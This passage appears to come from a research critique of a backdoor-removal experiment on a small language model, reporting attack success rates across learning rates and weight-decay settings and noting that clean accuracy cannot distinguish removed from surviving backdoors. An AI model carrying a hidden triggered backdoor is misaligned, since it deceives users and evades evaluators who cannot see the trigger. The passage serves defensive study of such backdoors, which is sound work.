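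At the two lower learning rates, the backdoor survived every run, with an ASR of 99% or 100%. At the highest rate, ASR fell to 33% without weight decay, 69% with the smaller amount of weight decay, and 0% with the larger amount. Clean accuracy was 99% in one of these three runs and 100% in the other two.

The last of these runs is a counterexample to the claim that removing a backdoor must reduce utility, but a narrow one, because the model is tiny and already solved nearly all its puzzles. Parekh reports accuracy only on the puzzles, so the training could have damaged other abilities undetected. Each score also comes from just 100 questions, too few to rule out a loss of two points.

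The removal also used 225,000 examples, counting repeats, compared with 500 for CROW. It is unclear how a defender would choose the right settings, because ASR at the highest learning rate didn't fall steadily as weight decay increased. With one run per setting, chance may explain some of the differences.

Clean accuracy was 99% or 100% in all nine runs, so it would not help the defender choose among them. The run that eliminated the backdoor scored 100%, as did several that left it fully working, so only someone who knew the trigger could have told them apart.
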